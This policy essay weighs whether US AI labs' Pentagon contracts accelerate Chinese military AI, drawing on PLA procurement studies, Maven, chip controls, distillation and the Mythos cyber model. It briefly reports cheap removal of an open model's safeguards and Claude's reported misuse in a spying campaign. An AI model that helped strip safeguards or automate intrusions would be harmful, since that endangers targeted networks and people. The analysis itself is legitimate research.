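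This option also works only if the United States can race once it notices China doing so. Labs that had never worked with the military might take too long to help. That is a reason to keep them prepared, with tested systems and staff who hold security clearances, but the Pentagon would not need to use their models to choose targets in the meantime.

### Greedy, insecure or both

Whether the right number is 3 or 5 depends on what China wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which want to expand for reasons other than safety, from insecure ones, which compete because they are afraid. Washington should deter the first kind. With the second it has to protect itself without adding to the fear. Glaser's main point is that a state can be both, so there are four kinds of rival to consider:

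| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Has little reason to race | Spiral model: threats provoke it and reassurance can calm it |
| **Greedy** | Deterrence model: strength holds it back and restraint tempts it | Strength is necessary but also frightens it, which can make it harder to deter |

If China belongs in the bottom right corner, both sides of the debate about the labs are partly right, because Beijing would be tempted if the labs abstained and alarmed if they took part. The United States would then do best with capabilities that block an attack on Taiwan without threatening the Chinese mainland or its nuclear forces, though general-purpose models are poorly suited to keeping those uses separate.

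Even a payoff of 5 would not prove that China is greedy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains in a note that a state seeking only security can find expansion useful if it believes that its rival is greedy. It then has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing always pays. A frightened China that took the United States for an aggressor would value a lead for its own protection, and an American analyst watching it race would see just what a greedy China would do. Reassurance might work in that case after all, by changing what Beijing believes about American aims and so lowering the 5. (Glaser concedes that some game theorists dislike payoffs that vary with the opponent and would model this over several rounds.)

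Taiwan makes the diagnosis harder. Glaser's essay argues that the Pacific and nuclear weapons protect the United States and China so well that they should have little to fear from each other. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and describes using force there as a matter of its own security. Even purely defensive weapons on the island look threatening to Beijing, since they might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. Glaser concludes that the conflict over Taiwan is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the status quo that a security dilemma makes worse, and that the United States has only bad options.

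Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) are more certain about China's motives. In *Scared Strait*, they call China a "determined revisionist" toward Taiwan and say that concessions will only invite more aggression. They were responding to Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, who had argued that Washington and Taipei do too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. But Kuo and his colleagues allow that China and the United States may be caught in a spiral even though China and Taiwan are not. Someone could therefore accept their argument about Taiwan and still worry that the labs' contracts increase China's fear of the United States.

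Other scholars doubt that China's motive matters so much. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always respond by competing. On that view, China would keep building military AI whether or not it was greedy and whether or not the labs abstained. Defense Priorities argues that military efforts to balance China hardly seem necessary, because its economy may be stagnating and it could undermine itself. If so, restraint would be less risky, even if China is greedy.

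A greedy China and an insecure one would differ most clearly in how they responded to American restraint. An insecure China would slow down after a credible pause, while a greedy one would use the time to get ahead. Washington does not want to test this on anything important. Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a side that is cheated loses little and learns something about the other's intentions. For military AI, each government could start by announcing one modest limit and watching whether the other followed. The limit could be a minimum time for an officer to review a proposed target, though outsiders would struggle to check compliance even with that.

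Much of the existing evidence fits more than one explanation. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that Chinese officials avoid talks on nuclear arms and missile defense but seem more interested in limits on AI, because they see a gap that may favor the United States. A supporter of deterrence can say that American strength created this interest. But a frightened China would also want to limit a stronger rival, and an ambitious China that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

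### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in June 2018, when Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. Its executives had described the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and GZERO Media suggested that China might have an edge in this area. The Next Web (2019) reported that Palantir had taken up Maven work itself, and that Peter Thiel, a Palantir founder, had called Google's withdrawal from Maven tantamount to treason.

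After Google left a gap, the PLA did not visibly exploit it, as expected under the deterrence model, or ease off because China felt a little safer, as expected under the spiral model. It kept to its long-planned program of intelligentization, its term for building AI into weapons, command and decision-making, and by 2023 it was asking suppliers for command systems much like the Pentagon's. Those requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether Google's decision made it want more or less.

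Google's withdrawal from Maven also left hardly any gap for China to exploit. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that Google's algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive said that the firm taking over would use ordinary Google cloud services for some of the work. Microsoft, like Palantir, Anduril and Amazon, also took on Maven work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. The Pentagon now plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh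 and Ayoub, 2026).

So Beijing saw one company hold back while the US government carried on. The software was also too crude for its loss to matter much in the short run. Kraus reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators in Somalia disconnected the system because they found it useless. The trade war that the United States and China began that year would have hidden any small effect on Chinese planning. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is "very difficult to know what's in the mind of your enemy".

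The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026, when other companies accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. As Fortune (2026) noted, Google could therefore tell its protesting staff that it was hardly alone. A lab that abstains by itself is acting unilaterally even within the United States. A pact among all the American labs would solve that problem, but they would still be holding back unilaterally with respect to China, because the pact would not bind Chinese companies or the PLA.

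Defenders of the labs' work often say both that refusing a contract is pointless, because a competitor will take it, and that refusing is dangerous, because China will take advantage. These claims undercut each other when only one company refuses, because if a competitor supplies an equally good model, American forces lose almost nothing and China gains no new opening. Most of the leading labs would have to refuse to weaken the Pentagon enough to tempt Beijing, or to do much to reassure it.

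The labs came closest to holding back before 2024, when OpenAI and Meta barred military use and Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons. China did not reduce its pressure in those years. Its hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. But the language models of the time could have done little to help attackers or defenders, so keeping them from the Pentagon did little to tempt or reassure China.

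## The case that China's military AI follows its own course

China's leaders had committed to military AI years before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, and much of what the PLA wants from AI is meant to address its own weaknesses. This casts doubt on an assumption shared by critics and defenders of the labs' Pentagon work, that American choices change what the PLA does. If China's program would have moved at the same pace without any frontier lab working for the Pentagon, the third step in the critics' argument fails, because the labs' work did not change what Beijing did.

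Cole McFaul of CSET, a research center at Georgetown, comes close to this view. CSET has collected thousands of the PLA's purchasing records, and in its *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies in them "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". But he is talking about whether the US can hold China back, and a program that can withstand sanctions might still speed up when its planners are frightened.

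### The doctrine and its dates

PLA writers describe modernization as three overlapping phases. Mechanization brought in modern machinery, informatization brings in networks and data, and intelligentization is supposed to bring in AI. In a 2017 speech to the Communist Party's 19th congress, Xi told the PLA to finish basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization (Bresnick 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*).

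China took two other steps in 2017. Early that year, according to the Strategy Bridge's June 2017 essay *数字化*, it set up a commission to direct military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and vice versa. In July, according to CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), it issued a national AI plan. The 2019 defense white paper noted the PLA's growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 ordered the PLA to develop all three phases together, and faster.

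When Xi gave that speech, OpenAI was a small research group and Anthropic did not exist. Google had begun work on Project Maven, but the public did not learn of it until 2018. Chinese leaders therefore cannot have adopted the goal in response to the labs' contracts.

Chinese planners could still have changed how hard they pursued intelligentized warfare. Bresnick notes that the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and that its definitions remain deliberately vague. This leaves open how many systems to buy and by when. A planner who read about Claude being used in an American command post could double a budget without changing the doctrine.

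### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

The labs' contracts came too late to explain the doctrine, but American policy came early enough to have influenced it. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon adopted the Third Offset strategy, a plan to use AI and other new technology to keep its lead over China and Russia. According to a Hoover Institution paper on intelligentization, China's reaction to this strategy shaped the PLA's priorities for innovation under Xi.

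*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which draws on 140 Chinese articles, opens by quoting Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Wang writes that the leading military powers released the Third Offset to widen the gap with possible opponents, and that China "urgently needs to catch up". CETC makes military electronics, so it had a commercial interest in this argument. Wang's fear may still be sincere, but the passage is better evidence that American programs are useful in Chinese budget arguments than that they determine the outcome.

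The PLA also reacted to AlphaGo's March 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A PLA journal published the summary of a workshop on the match and on AI in military command. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote that the PLA's response raised critical questions about how much human control China would keep over AI weapons, and that nobody could answer them yet.

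AlphaGo had no military customer, so the workshop is another sign that refusing Pentagon contracts would not have kept a lab out of Chinese planning. But the workshop also makes it harder to believe that the PLA follows a fixed timetable. If its theorists met to discuss a Go match, the PLA would probably also notice a chatbot with more than a million users in the Pentagon.

The PLA can also react to American military AI without being afraid. An earlier CSET study found that the PLA regards the United States as a "strong enemy" but also as a role model for developing AI. A role model can speed up an imitator by showing which ideas work. If the Pentagon finds that language models save its planners weeks, Chinese officers who want the same tools can point to that success, whatever they think of American intentions. The critics' security-dilemma argument leaves out this effect, and reassurance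 would not reduce it.

### Chinese scholars who thought they were behind

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied in detail the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that military intelligence in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers. Bresnick thinks the group probably overstated this.

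Many of their complaints were about the PLA itself. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy described military data kept only on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and several authors worried that its weapons would learn from exercises that don't resemble combat. They also distrusted the technology. Some doubted that officers would accept recommendations nobody could explain, and others feared that an enemy would tamper with the training data.

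Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expected AI weapons to harm strategic stability through more pre-emptive strikes and arms racing. Although they already understood the danger that the critics describe, they seemed to favor building the weapons anyway, because they thought the new systems would give the PLA its best chance of winning.

An engineer who writes that China lags may also be seeking funding. But Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA, so Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as signs of a present weakness. That is a sensible way to read cautious authors, though it could count an ordinary wish for better sensors as an admission of weakness.

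The articles are better evidence of what Chinese specialists pay attention to. Several describe reported American tests of AI systems, and Bresnick found a category of papers on how other militaries, mostly the American one, developed particular tools. That supports the second step in the critics' argument, that Beijing notices. But the last of these articles appeared in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out and a year before OpenAI changed its policy, so the labs' defense work cannot have caused the specialists' feeling that China is behind.

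### What the PLA asked for

In 2023 and 2024 the PLA published more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a language model to find and translate them, then read a large share by hand. They concentrated on command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

The PLA wanted decision support systems for its commanders, which gather information and suggest what to do, much as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System does. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast political events from news and social media. Most targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned damage after a strike. Many dealt with submarines. The PLA wanted software to recognize them by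 sound, and models of the ocean's normal noise and temperature to help it spot anything unusual.

The PLA also wanted results quickly. Suppliers often had three to six months, most budgets were small, and none of the documents was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and did not expect every one to succeed. The PLA was already in a hurry before the large American contracts, since the Pentagon did not give OpenAI its first award until June 2025.

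The PLA's interest in decision support has a largely domestic cause. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA doubts its own officers' ability to make decisions and hopes that machines will compensate. American companies did not create that problem and could not remove it by refusing a contract. China's 2017 national plan had already called for AI to support command and decision-making. Some requests had even less to do with the United States. The PLA asked for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, software to detect whether phone owners had gambled, and a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an epidemic.

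In other areas, the American influence is clear. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA consistently emphasizes countering American advantages, above all at sea and in space. American submarines concern the PLA because they are hard to detect and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. This concern is a long-standing reaction to the United States, and the PLA would want the same underwater sensors whether or not American submarines carried language models.

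The records omit classified requests, and a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by technique or task because many were vague or combined several, so their study can't show whether, for instance, the PLA's interest in language models rose after January 2024.

### How military-civil fusion works

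In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's defense factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has used it mainly to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) tested how far this had gone by examining 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more, which they sorted into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", or companies that report no state ownership.

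| | Organizations | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State-owned companies** | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| **Nontraditional vendors** | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| **Research institutions** | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The study does not print the two counts for state companies in its text. They follow from its other figures. About a quarter of the notices gave no value.)

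The old defense companies still received most of the money. CETC, Wang Li's employer, won the most contracts of any company, 90. The newer firms together won more contracts than the old companies, but most were small. The most successful newer firm was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a well-known speech recognition company.

Much of this works like ordinary public tendering. The PLA posts a notice, companies bid, and the winner gets a small contract. McFaul and colleagues explain that firms bid because a first public contract can lead to invitation-only contracts, which often have better margins than civilian sales, and because registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. Fusion therefore depends on commercial incentives as well as orders from above.

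The PLA had historically bought complete weapons systems only from state companies, but its Rocket Force bought a combat drone from Sichuan Tengden, a firm founded in 2016. The founder was a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the firm. The drone has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Civilian universities also win military contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that creates virtual targets for drones.

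McFaul and colleagues are unsure whether fusion policy produced this result. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors date from after 2010, including 73 founded between 2015 and 2017, and China's technology industry was growing fast in those years regardless of the policy. The cause makes little difference to the argument about American labs, because the suppliers existed either way.

The study also has rare data on pace. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues print 16. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use between the two periods, but the figures cover too short a time to show whether the rise was a response or normal growth. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, before the labs' recent turn to defense, but it used a different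 sample and method, so the two studies can't be combined to establish a trend.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and the visits to Zhipu

The PLA may not need a developer's cooperation to use its language models. Leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on private machines. The PLA or one of its contractors can install DeepSeek's model on a closed military network without asking DeepSeek. A Chinese developer that disliked military work would have little power to prevent this.

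Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek among the documents from 2023 and 2024. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later examples, which two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. By January 2026 it was looking for servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it named four model families, including Moonshot's Kimi, that had to run entirely offline and help build software and AI agents.

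A July notice concerned a cyber range, a practice environment for attacking and defending computer systems. The PLA specified DeepSeek and wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another notice that month concerned medical records. The uses run from paperwork to preparation for war, as they do at the Pentagon, and the published examples do not show how much of the use is of each kind. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

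The committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include electronic spying. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been for anything from sales meetings to joint work on hacking tools. The committees' Republican chairmen were also arguing for wider restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to make the visits sound as worrying as possible.

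Zhipu's technology is more worrying than the visits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China cite an American developer's finding, reported in September, that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Because the weights of Zhipu's model are public, removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. PLA hackers could have downloaded the model even if no officer had ever visited the company.

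Chinese companies built capable models for a civilian market, with state support, and the PLA wanted to use them. These purchases fit the claim that China is following its own course, since an army may buy a technology because it has become cheap, even if its rival is buying it too. But the purchases would look much the same if reading about GenAI.mil had influenced some of the officers who wrote the requests.

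### American models without an American contract

The PLA's course is less independent than its choice of Chinese models suggests, because American work also reaches it through channels unrelated to the Pentagon. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and military decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce them because the model's weights were public. Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies a few days after the report, when the PLA-linked researchers had already adapted it for military use.

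A second route is distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analyzed over 60 of them, and Reuters verified the papers and found about two dozen more.

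The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941, which handles military intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers wanted a model for sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The resulting model could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

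Cheung thinks the most valuable thing to capture from a model is the reasoning behind its answers, which is expensive to develop and harder to teach than the answers themselves. Cheung says Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing this reasoning for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. But the models in the two cases above are modest. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of its generation.

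The total of 80 papers and patents also overstates the American share, because distillation is a common technique that works on any model. AsiaOne reports that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and that the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. AsiaOne doesn't mention an American model in either case.

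More American capability may reach the PLA through Chinese companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international brand) of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The PLA has named models from five of the six in its notices. If the accusation is right, the PLA may already be running Chinese models with some capabilities copied from Claude and ChatGPT. China rejects the charge, and Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation. The PLA's interest in Chinese models did not depend on distillation, since it was asking for GLM by October 2024, at about the time the alleged copying began.

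Turning down the Pentagon would therefore not keep a frontier lab's work from the PLA. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but researchers there obtained its outputs anyway. Anthropic also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. A lab that wants to slow Chinese military AI can probably do more by detecting and blocking such copying than by refusing a defense contract.

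### Chinese roots and American speed

There is strong evidence that the PLA would have built military AI whatever American firms chose to do. It had the doctrine by 2017 and many of the suppliers soon afterward, and it hopes AI will solve some of its own problems. The evidence that it would have built at the same speed is much weaker, because most of the records only list what the PLA wanted or bought, and procurement notices seldom include the reasons for the timing.

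A real acceleration could easily go unseen. If the American example accounted for a quarter of the rise in contract awards between 2023 and 2024, that would be about 50 extra contracts, worth about $13 million in total at the study's average value. Nobody could pick them out among thousands of others. The effect might also appear in classified programs or weaker safeguards, neither of which would show up in public tenders.

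CSET's two collections of records end in December 2024, about six months before the Pentagon made the first of its awards to the labs, so they also cannot show whether the PLA responded to those awards. They do show that the PLA was already setting short deadlines, taking an interest in DeepSeek and issuing a growing number of contracts.

The notices that the House committees published extend into 2026 and show the PLA seeking language models for command systems and cyber training, which seems more ambitious than an office network in 2024. But the committees chose a few examples to make a case against Chinese models and did not measure how quickly the requests were growing. Chinese models had also improved greatly over those two years, which would have made the PLA more ambitious even if the Pentagon had bought nothing.

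Counting the PLA's requests from 2025 and 2026 by the same method as the earlier count would at least show whether the pace changed after the American deals. This may be hard to do, since Probasco and colleagues mention that the documents they collected are no longer accessible online.

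## The case that chips and model capability worry Beijing more than contracts

China could react strongly to American AI and still care little about the labs' Pentagon contracts. On this view, Chinese leaders watch what American models can do and which technology Washington keeps from them, so a frontier lab that sold nothing to the military would alarm them about as much as one that did. Critics of the contracts would be right that Beijing is responding but wrong about the cause, and refusing to work with the Pentagon would do little to reassure Chinese leaders.

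Chips provide the clearest evidence, because much of China's response to American chip policy shows up in trade.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

Washington began restricting China's access to chips before any frontier lab had a large defense business. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's biggest technology hardware company, and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, nearly two months before ChatGPT's release and fifteen months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. It tightened the rules a year later. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that the two administrations' measures "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system"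 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of the last AI chips Nvidia could still sell in China, then allowed them again in July in return for a share of the revenue, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. After meeting Xi in South Korea that autumn, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful processor for training and running AI models. Since January 2026 American officials have reviewed each application separately, and the chips incur a 25 percent tariff as they pass through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Ten Chinese companies won approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

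Beijing then kept most of the chips out. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August Chinese officials let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, a tenth of that allowance. Another 600,000 chips were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25.

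Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China as it tries to build its own chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a pile of 600,000 chips doesn't suggest a lack of customers. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society, explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's leading AI companies want the computing power, while its security officials want American chips only as a stopgap.

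Beijing's refusal of the chips makes more sense if its main fear is depending on a supply that Washington can cut off, as it did in April 2025. If Beijing were more afraid of falling behind in computing power, it would probably have taken the chips. If it does fear dependence more, more generous American licenses might not reassure it much, because Washington can withdraw them.

The latest change, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tightened controls by requiring licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need licenses too. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese users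 from renting chips abroad that they cannot import.

### Containment, hegemony and rare earths

Chinese officials and state media describe American technology policy as an attempt to hold China down. In July 2026, American officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called this "a typical form of AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests. The state-run Global Times describes calls to keep chips from China as "containment." The government's actions are better evidence of what worries it, because this language suits domestic audiences and trade negotiators whether or not officials are afraid.

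Beijing's largest response to the export controls has been to build its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of it. Chan also reports plans to produce 750,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips in 2026, along with 500,000 chips from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. The new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the type of machine that ASML is barred from selling to China, though commercial use is probably years away.

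The change in market share overstates the response a little, because domestic chips would gain share when Nvidia cannot sell, even if Chinese factories made no more of them. China had also wanted its own chip industry for decades. SMIC, now its leading chip manufacturer, dates from 2000, and in 2014 the government planned to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan judges that the controls greatly accelerated this effort. That is action-reaction, since an American step hastened a Chinese build-up, and it is better documented than any similar reaction to the labs' contracts.

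China also used its hold on rare earths, metals that go into magnets, electronics and weapons. It put export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls in October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the wider controls for a year, and it has since extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) describes a separate pause on controls for other critical minerals, now extended to January 27, 2027. Both governments were also raising tariffs in 2025, so chips can't fully explain these measures. But Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that the October 2025 truce was above all a promise not to escalate over American chip controls and Chinese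 controls on rare earths and minerals.

In June 2026 China retaliated on a smaller scale. After the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The Pentagon provoked this response by listing Chinese companies rather than by buying American AI.

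### Sixteen chips for a PLA laboratory

McFaul and Bresnick, who support tighter controls, argue in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that American chips help the Chinese military in two ways. They draw on CSET's collection of PLA purchasing documents.

McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, to study electromagnetic and infrared modeling with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The documents show that parts of the PLA were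 at least willing to try, but McFaul and Bresnick can't tell how much the PLA uses such chips, and many PLA requests specify domestic technology.

American-designed chips help the PLA indirectly through Chinese companies. DeepSeek and others trained their models on these chips, and the PLA then used the models. One unit wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted it for "psychological attack" and propaganda. Because commercial labs, not the government, build China's best models, McFaul and Bresnick expect that slowing the labs will also slow the PLA.

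The indirect argument is stronger. Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers, and export controls are unlikely to keep so few chips out of a country China's size. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and controls are much more likely to limit supply on that scale.

If McFaul and Bresnick are right, military AI and chip policy reinforce each other, and none of the steps requires an American lab to work for the Pentagon. The PLA's purchases give Washington a reason to restrict chip exports. China treats the restrictions as containment and builds more of its own chips. Some of those will probably run models for the PLA, and American export rules can't restrict them. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

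### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, less than two months after its fight with Hegseth. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that it exposed thousands. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* (2026) cites an assessment in which Mythos chained hundreds of vulnerabilities and wrote working attack code on its first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that comparing AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" would not be misplaced.

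Lee told DigiChina in May that Chinese officials had initially treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting China's access. Lee said they had since begun to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

By August, Bloomberg was reporting that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes (summarized in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*). The longest account, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026, in Ukrainian), adds that Beijing wanted a friendly mood before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24 and planned no immediate action against American AI companies. Officials were drafting possible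 sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. The many outlets that repeated the story all relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who may have wanted to influence the talks before the summit.

The National Security Agency was using Mythos by then. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that the agency was already testing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer later described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks and a search for weak points in Chinese ones. No published account reports that the agency has used Mythos to break into a Chinese network. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had banned Anthropic's products in March. The model that worried Beijing most therefore came from the lab with the worst relationship with the American military, and the lab's widely reported contract had nothing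 to do with Beijing's alarm.

### The model, its users or the locked door

Beijing could have feared Mythos itself, its use by the American government, or China's exclusion from it. There is some evidence for each.

Chinese officials seem to worry about powerful models whoever owns them. They have talked to Alibaba and other Chinese companies about reducing the risks of the companies' models, InternetUA reports, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed restricting access to future models according to how dangerous they are. By Anthropic's account, China also knew from experience what such models could do. In November 2025 the company accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations.

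But calling something an "offensive weapon" implies that someone would use it. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, linked the anxiety about Anthropic to a wider fear that American AI companies will share customers' data with the US government or military. Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges US Cyber Operations Against China* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that when he raised Chinese cyberattacks in May, Xi "talked about attacks we did in China", though Trump did not say that Xi mentioned Mythos.

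Chinese officials reportedly complained most directly about exclusion. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies since 2025. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required licenses for any foreigner to use Anthropic's strongest models, but it lifted the requirement two weeks later.

China's fear of being excluded from Mythos overlaps with its fear of the American government. A country that expects the National Security Agency to search its networks for flaws with Mythos would want to use the same model to find and fix them first. Access would protect China even if American spies kept spying on it. Triolo suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses, although Washington would worry about giving its rival a tool for attack. If Beijing dropped its complaints after such an offer, exclusion would look like their main cause.

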